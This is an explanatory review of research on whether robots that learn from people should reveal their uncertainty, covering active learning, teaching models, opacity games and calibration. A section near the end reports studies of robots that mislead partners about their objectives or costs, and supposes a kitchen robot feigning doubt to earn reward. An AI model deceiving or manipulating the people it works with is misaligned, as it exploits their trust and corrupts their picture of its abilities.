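# Should a robot that learns from people reveal what it does not know?

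## What a learning robot can reveal, and what trust means here

A robot learner changes its behaviour in response to what a person shows it, tells it or corrects. That person, its teacher, is usually an ordinary user rather than an engineer, because much of what the robot needs to know is particular to one home or workplace. The robot has better grounds for some of its choices than for others. Designers can let the teacher see which choices are well grounded, or they can build a robot that acts the same way regardless. Uncertainty disclosure is any signal to a person that a machine may be wrong or does not know something. Roboticists care about it because a well-placed signal could improve teaching, and psychologists of automation care because it could change how much people trust the machine.

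A household robot empties the dishwasher and is learning where its owner's dishes go. It is sure about eighteen of twenty dishes. It is unsure about a blue mug, which it has seen on a hook as often as in the cupboard, and a new glass bowl, which it has not yet seen anyone put away. "Unsure" here describes a state of the software in which no one place stands out as the probable one for a dish. The robot can put both dishes where it guesses they go, as quickly as it puts away the rest. It can also slow down, say that it is guessing, or ask.

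The difficulty is a familiar one in household robotics. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, give the request "put my cup back": a robot may recognise every cup on the table and still not know which one to lift or where to take it. An earlier tidying robot, in *Autonomous Planning Based on Spatial Concepts to Tidy Up Home Environments* (2020), dealt with such gaps by a threshold. For each candidate place C, its program multiplies the probability of meeting the object o there by the probability of the place itself, and keeps the largest product:

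P = max over C of p(o | C) · p(C)

If P falls below a set value λ, the robot asks "Where should I put this object?" and records the user's answer as the object's place. Under this rule the robot would ask about the glass bowl, which scores low for every place. It might not ask about the mug, which may score above λ for two places. To detect that kind of uncertainty, a designer needs the margin between the best option and the runner-up. Hough and Schlangen (2017) used this measure in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It* for a robot arm that picks up puzzle pieces on spoken request. The uncertainty a robot can disclose therefore depends on which measures its designers chose to compute.

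### How people teach robots

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback partly by the person's intent. The owner can evaluate what the robot did ("I didn't like where you put that"), instruct it by demonstrating the right behaviour or correcting the wrong one, or describe what they want with a rule ("everything we use daily goes on the lower shelf"). Some feedback isn't meant to teach, such as a grimace or the owner moving the mug after the robot has finished.

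Demonstrations and corrections give the robot different information. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as a reference for the best behaviour, independent of anything the robot has done. It defines a correction as a change, Δξ, to a stretch of the robot's own imperfect behaviour, ξ, such that the person prefers ξ + Δξ to ξ. A correction therefore shows that one behaviour is better than another, but not whether a third would be better still. An owner who takes the mug out of the robot's gripper and stands it on the counter has shown that the counter is better than the cupboard, but may have shown nothing about the hook.

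The timing of a correction is informative too. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) trained models on 876 corrections from 120 users. Comparisons between the corrected motion and the robot's original plan were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, while the robot's behaviour just before the interruption predicted well when people would step in. Wang also points out that the decision to step in is subjective, and that people sometimes interrupt a robot that is succeeding or let its errors pass.

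Either the robot or its teacher can start the exchange. The robot starts it with a query, a question whose answer would reduce its uncertainty. Engineers call choosing such questions deliberately active learning. Hu and colleagues compared the two arrangements with 18 people tidying objects in a simulated home. When the robot asked questions, participants reported less of a burden in keeping track of what it still had to learn. Overall workload did not differ significantly, and some people complained that questions during the task interrupted them.

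Current systems mix these sources. In *π*0.6*, the company Physical Intelligence (2025) trains a robot model on demonstrations, the robot's own experience and corrections. But the corrections come from expert operators, who know the machine far better than the owner of the dishes would.

### What a robot may be unsure of

The robot at the dishwasher may not know the state of the world, such as whether the cupboard is full or whether the object behind the plates is the mug. It may not know what the owner wants, as with the hook and the cupboard. Or it may know exactly where the bowl goes but be unsure whether its gripper can hold wet glass. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) insist on separating this last kind of uncertainty from the others, because a robot can be physically capable of a task while unsure about an object or the right course of action.

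A separate literature covers robots' uncertainty about their own ability. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) argues that machines which cannot indicate the limits of their competence invite misuse and disuse. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot ran 100 simulations of each navigation task, compared the expected rewards with a minimum, and reported its confidence on a five-grade scale from "very bad" to "very good", as in "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Such a report helps a person decide whether to take over, but it contains no question for a teacher to answer. A bare "I'm not sure" about the bowl has the same weakness, because the owner cannot tell whether to name a shelf, open a cupboard door or catch the bowl.

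Teaching can remove only some of a robot's uncertainty. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, borrow from machine learning the distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment. One sentence from the owner removes the doubt about the bowl, but no lesson will tell the robot whether a child will be standing in front of the cupboard at eight o'clock. The mug may involve both kinds of uncertainty. If the owner really does hang it up on some days and shelve it on others, teaching can tell the robot how often each happens, but not where the mug will go tonight.

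Sun and colleagues complain that researchers use uncertainty, ambiguity and vagueness interchangeably, and they separate the terms by their causes. Uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge. For example, a robot told to pick up the toy car from under the table may be unable to see whether the car is there. Ambiguity arises when an expression fits two or more things, as "the apple on the table" does when there are several apples. Vagueness comes from concepts without clear boundaries, such as "thoroughly" in "Clean this table thoroughly".

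These problems have different remedies. For the toy car, Sun and colleagues recommend that the robot move and look, so that it doesn't have to ask the person. An ambiguous "put my cup back" calls for a question with a short list of answers. A vague "keep the good glasses somewhere high" will stay a little vague whatever the owner replies. Some systems look for these problems only in the wording of the request. The instructions to a household agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) require it to ask when a request contains an ambiguous reference, such as "that drink" when several drinks are present, or a subjective word, such as "favorite" or "my". "Empty the dishwasher" contains neither, so these instructions don't require the robot to ask where the bowl goes, even though it doesn't know.

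### How a robot can show its uncertainty

Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, divide the exchange into six steps, three for the robot and three for the person. Each has some uncertainty, can express it to some extent, and can to some extent detect the other's. In the kitchen, the robot's estimates of where the mug belongs are split, and its arm slows down. The owner has to recognize the slowness as doubt and not as a low battery. The owner may never have decided where the mug belongs, and answers "cupboard, I suppose". The robot then has to register the "I suppose", or it will store a tentative answer as a firm rule.

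The exchange can fail at any of these steps. Leusmann and colleagues offer the loop as a way of thinking about the exchange and report no experiment of their own. They also treat the robot's predictions as a direct measure of its uncertainty, which is accurate only to the extent that the robot is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy.

A robot has several channels for the signal:

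- **Words.** The robot says that the mug "probably" goes in the cupboard. Bector and colleagues cite earlier work in which phrases such as "likely" corresponded to numerical probabilities systematically but imperfectly.
- **Numbers.** A screen shows 55 per cent beside the cupboard. This is exact, but it demands attention and some ease with statistics.
- **A question.** "Hook or cupboard?" admits the doubt and asks for the cure at once. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a wordless version, in which a robot arm shows two motions that carry a chair leg to different places and the teacher picks one.
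- **Movement.** The arm slows, or waits above the shelf before it lets go.
- **Light and projection.** A lamp turns amber over the mug. Leusmann and colleagues mention light as a channel for goals or uncertainty, and augmented reality, images laid over the user's view, for a robot's next actions.
- **Touch.** Habibian and colleagues describe a leg exoskeleton that tries out several gaits while the wearer reports which feels best. The wearer feels in their own body what the machine has not yet settled.

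Some direct evidence supports using movement to show doubt. Hough and Schlangen ran their puzzle-piece robot in two versions. The first moved faster the more confident it was and waited up to three seconds over a piece when it was unsure. The second moved at the same maximum speed whatever its confidence. Eleven people watched videos and rated how confident the robot seemed. Their ratings correlated with the robot's internal measure of confidence at 0.73 for the first version and 0.40 for the second. So people can read degrees of doubt from speed and pauses, at least as onlookers. None of the eleven was teaching the robot or had a chance to correct it.

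Words probably convey more than body motion does. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), viewers of robot videos predicted the robot's movements correctly about 44 per cent of the time from expressive body motion, 82 per cent from audio and 88 per cent from text. Viewers were predicting where the robot was going, not judging how sure it was, so this is only weak evidence about disclosing uncertainty.

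### Trust, reliance and correction

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure this attitude by questionnaire. Reliance is the act of accepting the machine's action or answer without changing it. A correction replaces the machine's action or answer with a better one.

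*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews studies of a stricter standard, appropriate reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Suppose the robot puts nineteen dishes in the right places and the mug in the wrong one. An owner who never opens the cupboard accepts all twenty placements, and so over-relies on the robot in the only case where its choice should have been rejected. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about accurate systems in general, that high agreement may reflect mere compliance.

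The robot might say "I'm guessing about this one" as it shelves the mug. The owner might like the robot more for saying so, and perhaps trust it more, but leave the mug where it is because it's late. The robot then gets no correction. It may even wrongly conclude that it guessed right, since, as Metz and colleagues note, a learner can interpret a person's silence as agreement. Or the owner might move the mug to the right place the next morning while the robot is charging, which leaves the robot's record of the kitchen wrong.

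Studies have found a gap between how much people trust automation and how much they rely on it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust and dependence, or reliance. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. How people feel about a robot can also differ from how competent they think it is. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's expressions after a failure made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. Willingness to give the robot another try was 90 per cent after one failure and 63 per cent after two.

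### From disclosure to better learning

The case for a robot that reveals its doubts usually rests on a chain of effects:

disclosure → belief about the robot → trust → correction → better learning

Each arrow is a separate claim about what people or machines do. For disclosure to change belief, the teacher has to notice the signal and read it correctly. Some good evidence supports this link. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), people who saw a robot state its limitations rated the situation as much less ambiguous than people who saw control statements (1.87 against 3.52). But people can find a situation clear and still hold a wrong belief about it. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a 26-item questionnaire on how transparent a robot seems, meaning how legible, predictable and well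 explained people find its behaviour. An owner could give the robot top marks on every item and still be wrong about which two dishes it does not know.

Learning what the robot does not know could raise or lower a person's trust in it. The owner who learns that the robot is guessing about the mug may think less of its competence or more of its honesty, and a single trust score can hide both changes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) avoids part of this problem by asking participants separately how confident an AI partner sounds, how likely it is to be correct, and what they would do next: accept, undo, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction.

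A disclosure that raises trust could even reduce the number of corrections, because an owner who trusts the robot has less reason to check the cupboard. A correction improves learning only if the robot observes it, connects it with the right dish and did not already know the answer. An owner who moves a plate that the robot had placed correctly teaches it something false.

Disclosure may not go with more correction, even if it goes with more trust and trust goes with more correction. Suppose that, across a group of people, disclosure correlates with trust at 0.6 and trust correlates with correction at 0.6, both strong results for research of this kind. The correlation between disclosure and correction can still lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Two positive correlations guarantee that the third is positive only when their squares add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 0.72. Randomly assigning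 people to a robot that discloses or one that does not shows the effect of disclosure only on the outcomes the experimenters measured, so a study that measured trust but not correction would leave the effect on correction unknown.

Not every effect of disclosure has to depend on trust. An owner who thinks poorly of the robot may still answer when it asks "Hook or cupboard?", and the answer is just as useful. So a study in which disclosure leaves trust unchanged, or lowers it, does not show that the robot will learn less.

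## Formal models of when revealing uncertainty pays

Researchers have used mathematical models to work out how much people and robots gain when the robot reveals what it does not know. These models mostly leave out whether people notice the signal, how they feel about it and whether they make the effort to respond. They therefore treat disclosure as leading directly to better teaching or teamwork.

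### Entropy and active learning

To choose its questions well, a robot needs a measure of its own uncertainty. Engineers usually use entropy. If the robot gives each possible place i for a dish the probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. The blue mug, split evenly between hook and cupboard, has an entropy of 1 bit. The glass bowl has 3 bits if it could equally well go in any of eight places. A plate with a 97 per cent chance of belonging in one cupboard and a 3 per cent chance of belonging in another has about 0.2 bits. A robot that asked whenever entropy exceeded half a bit would ask about the mug and the bowl but not about the plate.

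Entropy measures how spread out the robot's estimates are, not whether they are right. A robot that assigns 97 per cent probability to one cupboard has an entropy of 0.2 bits whether or not that cupboard is the right one.

In active learning, the robot considers each question it could ask, the possible answers, the probability of each answer and the entropy that would remain afterwards. It then asks the question with the largest expected gain:

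expected gain = H(now) − average H(after the answer)

High entropy alone does not make a question worth asking, because no answer can remove uncertainty that comes from chance.

A well-chosen question can also inform the teacher. In one version of the chair-leg question that Habibian and colleagues discuss, both motions begin with the same grasp but put the leg in different places. The person can tell from this that the robot has learned how to grasp the leg but not where to put it.

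A question with two possible answers gives the robot at most one bit of information on average, because the robot does not know the answer in advance. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) start from this limit in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* and argue for letting the teacher choose the examples. Their robot learns what a person wants from pairs of motions in which one is better than the other. Each pair rules out a share V of the robot's current beliefs about the person's preferences, which gives −log₂(1 − V) bits. Ruling out half of them gives 1 bit, and ruling out three quarters gives 2.

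Suppose the robot gambles on a question that might rule out three quarters. A quarter of the time it gets its 2 bits, and otherwise it gets about 0.4, which averages to 0.8 and is worse than an even split. A teacher who knows the answer can show the pair that rules out three quarters and deliver the 2 bits every time. In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, a robot with an ideal teacher needed about half as many rounds as a robot that chose its own questions. (The one-bit limit applies only to two-way questions. "Where does this bowl go?" can gain 3 bits at once if there are eight places to choose from.)

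Bits measure how far a lesson narrows the robot's beliefs, and a lesson can narrow them in a poor direction. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore write the improvement from one round as a product:

Δφ = V / (1 − V) × Q

Here φ measures how closely the robot's beliefs match what the person wants, and Q measures how much worse the discarded beliefs were than average. If the robot discards better-than-average beliefs, Q is negative and the lesson lowers φ.

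The ideal teacher in these simulations knows exactly what the robot believes. An ordinary owner does not, and this is where disclosure comes in.

### Ten dishes, two unknown

In a smaller kitchen with ten kinds of dish, a robot might not know where two of them belong. Each demonstration teaches it where one kind goes. A teacher who cannot see which two the robot does not know can only demonstrate the kinds in some order, without repeating any. The robot has learned everything it needs once both unknown kinds have been demonstrated.

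The teacher shows some of the eight known dishes before both unknown ones, some between them and some after both, and on average these three groups are equal in size. An average of 8/3 dishes, or about 2.7, therefore remain after the teacher shows the second unknown dish. By then the teacher has given an average of 10 − 8/3 = 2 × 11/3, or about 7.3, demonstrations. A teacher who is told which dishes are unknown needs only two. There are 45 ways to pick two dishes out of ten, so telling the teacher which two are unknown conveys log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits.

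The same reasoning gives k(n + 1)/(k + 1) demonstrations when the robot lacks k dishes out of n. For ten dishes:

| Dishes the robot does not know | Average demonstrations without disclosure | Demonstrations with disclosure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 9.8 | 8 | 1.8 |

Disclosure saves many demonstrations when the robot has only a few gaps among many things it knows. If the robot doesn't know two of fifty kinds of dish, an uninformed teacher needs 34 demonstrations on average, while an informed one needs two. Disclosure saves few demonstrations when the robot knows almost nothing, because nearly any demonstration is useful.

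These averages also understate the uninformed teacher's disadvantage. The teacher may have covered both dishes by the seventh demonstration but cannot know it, and would have to show all ten to be certain.

In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) proved that a teacher who does not know how the learner represents the task or which rules it considers, and does not interact with it, can do no better than giving random examples. With interaction, the same teacher can efficiently find a set of examples close to the best possible one.

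A teacher can test a learner instead of relying on it to reveal what it doesn't know. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) models a teacher who cannot fully observe the learner and so gives it exams. The teacher estimates the learner's state from the results, and the learner provably improves faster than it would by passive learning. An owner could likewise test the kitchen robot by handing it each dish and seeing where the robot puts it. But finding two gaps could take up to ten trials, so a robot that discloses its gaps saves its owner testing as well as teaching.

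A robot that asked about the two dishes would do just as well here as one that pointed them out, except that asking would interrupt its owner. Pointing them out has an advantage when the teacher knows a rule that covers more than one case. An owner who sees the robot hesitate over a glass bowl may say that all the glass goes on the top shelf, so the robot also learns where to put a glass jug it has not yet seen.

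### When the teacher's picture is wrong

A robot may need to tell a teacher more than once what it does not know. Mirenzi and Admoni describe a household robot that learns to set the table from several members of a family. One person teaches it about cutlery on Monday, and on Thursday another corrects where it puts the mug. The first person missed Thursday's lesson, so they later teach the robot about the mug again.

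Mirenzi and Admoni define teacher-model drift as the gap, measured in bits, between what the teacher thinks the robot believes and what it actually believes. A lesson that the teacher did not see increases the drift by the number of bits in that lesson. The robot can reduce the drift with an "understanding statement", which in their system is a pair of motions that shows the teacher something the robot already believes.

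What the robot should reveal depends on who is teaching it. In one worked example, a teacher has missed a lesson, which causes 2 bits of drift. Summarising the robot's average belief removes 0.68 bits of it, while inferring what this teacher is likely to have wrong and correcting that removes all 2. In simulations with four teachers taking turns, drift reduced the advantage of teacher-chosen examples, and targeted corrections recovered more of that advantage than summaries did. In the family's case, the robot would tell Monday's teacher that it is no longer uncertain about the mug, which Thursday's teacher doesn't need to hear.

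To target its statements, the robot has to keep a model of what each teacher believes about it. It also assumes that teachers take in every statement and reason about their own lessons the same way the robot does. This is a strong assumption, because real teachers forget things and sometimes aren't looking.

Revealing a gap in the robot's knowledge also cannot improve teaching if the robot is unable to learn what is missing. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019) models a robot that learns to sort objects into bins. Each time the teacher picks up an object, the robot indicates the bin where it expects the object to go. Its speed is its maximum speed multiplied by the probability it gives to that prediction, so a slow movement means low confidence. The simulated teacher uses the direction and speed to estimate the robot's beliefs, then picks the example that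 should most improve the robot's performance.

Huang and colleagues ran this model with 50 objects, three bins and several ways for the teacher to be mistaken about the robot. When the robot merely started with different beliefs from those its teacher expected, feedback led to better examples and a better-trained robot. In other runs, the robot lacked a feature it needed for the sorting rule, or learned a separate rule for each bin when it should have learned a common one. No set of examples could have taught it the task in those runs, and feedback did not improve its performance.

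Feedback still helped the teachers in those runs, who greatly overestimated the robot's performance without it. A teacher who received feedback and allowed for several possible kinds of learner could estimate that performance almost perfectly and see when to stop. For example, a household robot that cannot tell glass from clear plastic will never learn a rule about glass, and its owner would be better off knowing this after three demonstrations than after thirty.

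### A game in which hiding wins

All these models assume that disclosure has little or no downside. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) instead models a robot that can reveal itself only through its actions, where an action that informs the person may delay the job. Legible motion, for example, is designed to let an onlooker tell early where the robot is heading, but a robot that exaggerates its reach towards a block takes longer to get there.

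In the model, a person and a robot work together and receive the same reward, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. The robot has a hidden type, θ, which is either "capable" or "confused". The person knows how probable each type is but not which one the robot is. The person holds a belief b, the probability that the robot is capable, and revises it while watching the robot move. Both partners act simultaneously at each step, for a fixed number of steps.

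Sagheb and colleagues find the best behaviour with a value equation:

V(s, b) = r(s) + max over a of Σᵢ b(θᵢ) · V(F(s, b, a_H, a_R,i))

V is the total reward the pair can expect from situation s when the person holds belief b, and r(s) is the reward they collect immediately. A plan a contains one action for the person, a_H, and one for each type of robot, a_R,i. The function F gives the next situation and belief. The sum weights the future reward with each type of robot by the probability the person assigns to that type, and the pair follow the plan with the highest total. Because V depends on the person's belief, it includes the value of information, so a move away from the goal can be best if what the person learns from it is worth more than the lost time.

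A transparent robot acts in a way that lets the person work out its type. An opaque robot acts the same way whatever its type. Sagheb and colleagues call a starting point fully opaque if the person ends up with the same belief whichever type the robot is, no matter what the person does. This happens, for example, when the robot never moves. They call a starting point rationally opaque if the person's belief is guaranteed to be the same for both types only when the person acts optimally.

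Their smallest example is a five-step game in which a person and a robot move together along a line from 0 to 2. The pair scores 1 point for finishing at the block at position 0, 2 points for finishing at the block at position 2, and nothing for finishing anywhere else. At each step the person moves the pair 0.2 in either direction or waits. A capable robot can add 0.1 in either direction, but a confused robot can add 0.1 only towards the near block. The person starts out believing there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot is capable.

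Sagheb and colleagues found that a start at position 0.6 is fully opaque, because both types of robot should head for the near block whatever the person does. A start at position 1.0 is only rationally opaque. Both types should again head for the near block if the person plays well, but if the person strays to the right, the far block comes within reach and a capable robot turns round, which reveals that it is capable.

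These results depend heavily on how fast the person learns. Suppose instead that the pair start at 1.1, and that the person recognises the robot's type from a single move. Going straight for the near block takes four steps and earns 1 point with either type. With five steps available, the person can afford to wait for one. A capable robot moves to 1.2, and the pair then reach the far block with time to spare. A confused robot moves to 1.0, and the pair still reach the near block in the remaining four steps. The expected reward is

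0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

against 1 for going straight to the near block, so it pays for the robot to reveal its type.

With four steps, if the person waits as before and the robot is confused, the pair cannot reach the near block. They are at 1.0 with three steps left, can cover only 0.9, and finish with nothing, so the expected reward falls to 0.2 × 2, or 0.4. If the person instead moves left during the first step, a capable robot that reveals itself by moving right leaves the pair at 1.0, too far from both blocks, and the expected reward is 0.8. Hiding yields 1, so the one-step difference makes it the better choice, even when the person learns as fast as possible.

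The published example from position 0.6 assumes a slow learner. Someone who recognised the robot's type from one move should immediately step right. The pair would then be at 0.9 with a capable robot, four steps from the far block, or at 0.7 with a confused one, where they could still get back to the near block. The expected reward would again be 1.2, and disclosure would be worthwhile.

Sagheb and colleagues do not state the learning rate behind this example. But in the game from 1.0, the person's belief ends at 0.4 after a capable robot turns round, which is consistent with someone whose belief shifts by only 0.1 a step. After one revealing move from 0.6, such a person would be 30 per cent sure that the robot was capable. Going for the far block would then be worth at most 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the person would sensibly turn back. By the value equation, revealing from 0.6 is worthwhile only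 if the belief shifts by more than about 0.35 a step.

The slow learner in the published example also ends up misinformed. Both types of robot move left throughout, and the slow learner's belief that the robot is capable drops from 20 per cent to zero, even when the robot is capable. Someone who knew that both types would play this way would have stayed at 20 per cent. If the slow learner were also the robot's teacher, they might give a capable robot lessons it did not need.

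Sagheb and colleagues repeated the analysis over many starting points and prior beliefs, both on the line and with a simulated robot arm that had three targets. Hiding uncertainty was best from a smaller share of starting points when the interaction was longer or the person learned faster. With an ideal learner, it was still sometimes best in very short interactions. It was best more often with simulated people who forgot what they had learned after every step.

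### Opaque robots with real partners

Sagheb and colleagues tested whether real people would do better with opaque robots, using tasks in which, according to the value equation, the robot should hide its type. They compared a robot that did so with a transparent version, whose reward included a bonus for actions that revealed its type.

In an online study, 30 people shared control of a simulated car while passing, turning and parking. Each drive lasted three steps. The teams earned significantly more with the opaque car, both overall and in passing and turning separately.

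In person, 13 people built six-block towers with a robot arm that could lift either any block or only small ones. They correctly guessed which type of robot they had in 48 per cent of trials with the opaque robot, which is about chance, and in 75 per cent with the transparent robot. They still earned more with the opaque robot. Neither the online nor the in-person group clearly preferred one robot over the other.

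The scoring of the tower task probably explains much of this. A pair gained 0.5 points when both partners picked the same block and lost 0.5 when they picked different ones, while each taller block added only 0.1. A mismatch therefore left a pair 1 point worse off than a match, as much as ten taller blocks would add, and a tower had room for only six. People could easily match a robot that chose the same small block whatever the robot's type, and they had little to gain from discovering that it could have lifted a bigger one.

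The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the online comparison treats 180 pairs of drives from 30 people as independent, which tends to exaggerate how certain a difference is. Even so, the studies are reasonable evidence that people can work well with a robot whose abilities they have misjudged or never discovered, at least when the job is short and coordination matters most. Sagheb and colleagues measured reward and preference but not trust, and nobody taught the robot anything.

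### What the game leaves out

The case for hiding depends partly on the robot being able to reveal its type only by moving. Suppose that in the four-step game from 1.1 a capable robot could switch on a light before the first step. The pair would go right and reach the far block in three steps if the light was on, and go left and reach the near block in four if it was off. The expected reward would be 1.2, compared with 1 for hiding. In a game with a shared reward, a free and truthful signal can never leave an ideal partner worse off, because the partner can always ignore it.

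Real signals take some attention, but a robot can use words and lights without changing its path. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) kept the control policy the same throughout and found that visual or spoken feedback reduced the corrective input people gave. Showing the robot's full set of beliefs brought no consistent further benefit.

The more serious omission is teaching. Sagheb and colleagues introduce their problem with a robot that someone has been teaching to stack blocks, but the robot's type never changes during the game. A confused robot stays confused no matter how clearly it reveals this, and the person can only work around it. The model therefore leaves out the main benefit of disclosure for a robot learner, which is that the teacher can clear up the confusion.

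As a rough guide, the robot in the ten-dish example saves an average of 5.3 demonstrations if it reveals its two gaps by pausing once over each unfamiliar dish. Hiding the gaps would be better only if each pause burdened the household more than about 2.7 demonstrations would, which is hard to imagine for a pause of a few seconds.

This comparison assumes that the owner is willing to teach and that the robot will handle the same dishes again. In a holiday flat, guests who leave in the morning have no reason to teach the robot where the bowl goes, and its pauses only slow down the washing-up. Sagheb and colleagues' point about short interactions fully applies in this case.

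The value of a sign from the robot also depends on how many things the robot might lack. In the block game, it might lack only one skill. If someone could teach that skill, a person who thought the robot 80 per cent likely to be confused could teach it without waiting for a sign, and would waste the lesson one time in five. With ten dishes and two gaps, a teacher who doesn't wait for a sign wastes nearly three quarters of the demonstrations.

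### Robots with objectives of their own

The robot in Sagheb and colleagues' game may withhold information, but it has no motive to exploit its partner. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) examines what happens when the robot's objective differs from the person's. In this model, trusting the robot means assuming that it pursues its objective without choosing its actions to influence the person.

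In the example, a person and a robot are setting a table. Both want plates on it, but each would rather the other carried them. In each of two rounds, either partner can bring up to two plates, but they cannot both carry at once. At the end, each receives a point for every plate on the table, minus a penalty for their own effort. The penalty for carrying u plates in one round is 0.2u² for the robot and 0.25u² for the person. The person does not know that the robot's coefficient is 0.2.

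If the person knew the robot's cost figure, the robot would bring two plates in each round. It would earn 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person would earn 4. When the person doesn't know the figure, the robot can do better by bringing one plate and then stopping. An honest robot would bring a single plate only if its cost figure were above 1/3, since otherwise a second plate would be worth the effort. The trusting person therefore concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and fetches two plates, which brings the total to three. The robot earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the person earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. Compared with the case where the person knows the figure, the robot gains 0.4 points and the person loses 2.

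People can partly protect themselves if they realise that the robot may be trying to influence them. Losey and Sadigh also calculated the outcome for a person who already had good reason to believe that the robot's costs were low. Carrying a single plate still misled a trusting person, but it did not change the mind of someone alert to manipulation, and with the alert person the robot did best to carry all four.

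Misleading behaviour can sometimes benefit the person. Losey and Sadigh also simulated a person and a robot pushing a table towards a goal. A robot that modelled its partner as trusting began by pulling the table the wrong way, which convinced the person that it put little weight on reaching the goal and that they should take over. Total costs were lower for both partners than when the robot did not try to exploit the person's uncertainty. But the strategy could backfire with simulated people who drew no conclusions from the robot's movements, because the robot then wasted its effort.

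Losey and Sadigh tried a similar strategy on ten volunteers balancing a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. The robot was rewarded both for keeping the pendulum upright and for getting the person involved, and it deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start of the task. People then put in more effort, and the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time.

The volunteers rated their understanding of this robot's objective at 5.05 on a seven-point scale, not significantly below the 5.45 they gave a robot that always helped. But their agreement that its goal was to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45. They misjudged its goal while remaining almost as confident that they understood it.

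Losey and Sadigh suggest that robots that mislead people about objectives could be useful in rehabilitation, where a machine that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do. A robot could also mislead people by showing doubt it does not have. If its designers rewarded it for involving its owner, a kitchen robot could earn more reward by pausing over plates it already knew how to put away. An owner who took every pause as honest would keep putting away dishes that the robot could have handled alone.

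## Whether a machine's stated confidence can be believed

Disclosure helps only if the robot is unsure in the cases where it is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, it can mislead its teacher without any motive to do so. In the ten-dish example, two demonstrations were enough because the robot paused over the two dishes it did not know. If it had paused over two dishes at random, a teacher who trusted the pauses and stopped after two demonstrations would have covered both of the dishes it did not know only one time in 45.

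### How engineers estimate uncertainty

One method is to train several models on the same task, each from different random starting settings, and see where their answers differ. Five models trained on the same hundred examples of plates going into one cupboard will give the same answer about plates. None of those examples includes the glass bowl, so the models' answers about it will probably differ. Training five models takes about five times as much computation as training one, and models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

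To reduce computation, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tried using a single language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. They gave it 20 prompts containing different randomly chosen examples and calculated each option's probability from how often the model picked it. In some scenarios the model never picked the correct option, which therefore received a probability of zero.

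A second method uses the model's own probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and multiplying the probabilities of those in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so "in the cupboard to the left of the sink" can score far below "cupboard" even if the model strongly favours that cupboard. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling the options A, B, C and so on, and using the probability of a single letter. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that commercial providers usually hide the probabilities, so outsiders often can't use this method.

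However, anyone can ask a model the same question repeatedly and measure how much its answers vary. If seven of ten answers amount to "cupboard" and three to "hook", the entropy is 0.88 bits, close to the 1 bit of an even split. Grouping the answers by meaning first keeps "cupboard" and "in the cupboard" from counting as a disagreement. This method needs ten answers to assess one, and it measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will have an entropy of zero.

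The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to have the model state it, either as a number or with a hedge such as "probably". But that statement is just more text from the same model, and it may have little connection with other measures of the model's confidence.

### Calibration and discrimination

To find out whether a machine's confidence matches its accuracy, testers sort its answers into groups by stated confidence. They compare confidence with accuracy in each group and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

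calibration error = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of answers and nₘ the number in group m. Suppose the kitchen robot puts away ten dishes. It states 90 per cent confidence for five of them and gets all five right. It states 60 per cent for the other five and gets two right. Its calibration error is

(5/10) × |1.0 − 0.9| + (5/10) × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

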